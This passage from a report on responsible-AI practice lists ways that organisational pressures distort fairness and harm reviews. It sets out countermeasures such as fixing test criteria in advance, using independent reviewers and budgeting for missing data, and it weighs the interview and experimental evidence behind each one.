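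| Distortion | Sign | Countermeasure | Support for the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy repairs crowd out serious ones | The team has closed many small faults, but the worst has no budget or date | Rank by severity before estimating the work | Argument |
| The team adjusts its criteria to fit the results | The criteria carry a later date than the tests | Set criteria before anyone sees results | Argument |
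| Features and deadlines displace fairness | No fairness task in the project plan has an owner | Write fairness into the product requirements | Interviews |
| Groups without data never get a test | The same groups are missing from every report | Set aside a budget for missing data | Interviews show the need; the remedy is untested |
| Customers or the press decide severity | A harm moves up the list after a news story, although the facts haven't changed | Ask outsiders to rate severity | Argument |
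| Reviewers give way to launch dates | The reviewer reports to the person launching the product | Use a reviewer outside the product's chain of command | Argument and former staff's accounts |
| Patches replace repairs | The list of blocked words keeps growing | Retest other groups and set a date for a full repair | Interviews show the need; the remedy is untested |
| Automated review misses harms | The company reports speed and volume but no error rate | Recheck a random sample without showing reviewers the software's decisions | Argument |
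| Staff treat the review as paperwork | Teams fill in forms after the work is done | Show staff how their own product could cause harm | One small experiment |

The interviews by Boufaied and colleagues support writing fairness into the requirements, but they didn't compare similar projects with and without such a requirement. The wording also matters, because developers need to be able to test whether a product meets the requirement. Boufaied and colleagues quote a requirement for a loan system to treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background, which is too vague to measure. Developers could test for a word error rate of at most 12% for every accent in live meetings.

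Setting criteria before testing should help because people who have just seen a 14% error rate can easily persuade themselves that 15% was always a sensible limit. Organizations can also loosen their criteria later, as UK police chiefs did with their face-search threshold. An outsider can ask when a company set its criteria and whether it has changed them since.

Krieger's account supports using a reviewer outside the product's chain of command, because people whose employer judges them on launches have a reason to play down risks. Separation alone may not be enough, since the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed had a separate governance team and data scientists still ignored its templates. The reviewer probably also needs the power to delay a release. Meta's privacy teams may have been losing that power in early 2025, according to a report by The Information that EMARKETER cites.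 To prevent endless delays, the company can set a deadline, after which a senior executive decides and signs the record.

Several teams told Madaio and colleagues that managers would not pay for a test without evidence of a gap, but only the test could provide that evidence. A company can avoid this problem by setting aside money for missing data each year, before anyone has proved a need.

Participants in the same study also wanted a shared store of test data and a list of groups that every team in the company had to consider. Madaio and colleagues doubt that central guidance would reflect the needs of marginalised groups if the same commercial priorities shaped it.

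Ratings from outsiders could correct for a team's narrow experience. Some participants planned to test their products on data from colleagues, and one said this data would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". The outside raters should know what the fault does to each person, but not what the repair would cost, which customer complained or whether the press has reported the fault. None of these studies tested whether outside ratings change what a company repairs.

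Nahar and colleagues tested a way to get reluctant staff to take the review seriously. They used AI to write short stories about harm that a participant's own project might cause, and chose ones that were concrete, severe and surprising. In one example of the style, maintenance software delays repairs to an accessible lift because it is rarely used, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it.

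The researchers compared these stories with more ordinary ones in a study of 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI. Participants who saw the vivid stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms and identified five times as many new categories of harm. The study didn't follow them long enough to show whether they kept this up or changed their products.

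The method could also distort a ranking, because a dramatic story about a trapped employee may lead a team to rank a rare harm above an equally serious common one. The team should use such stories to add harms to its list, then rank them using test results and affected people's accounts.
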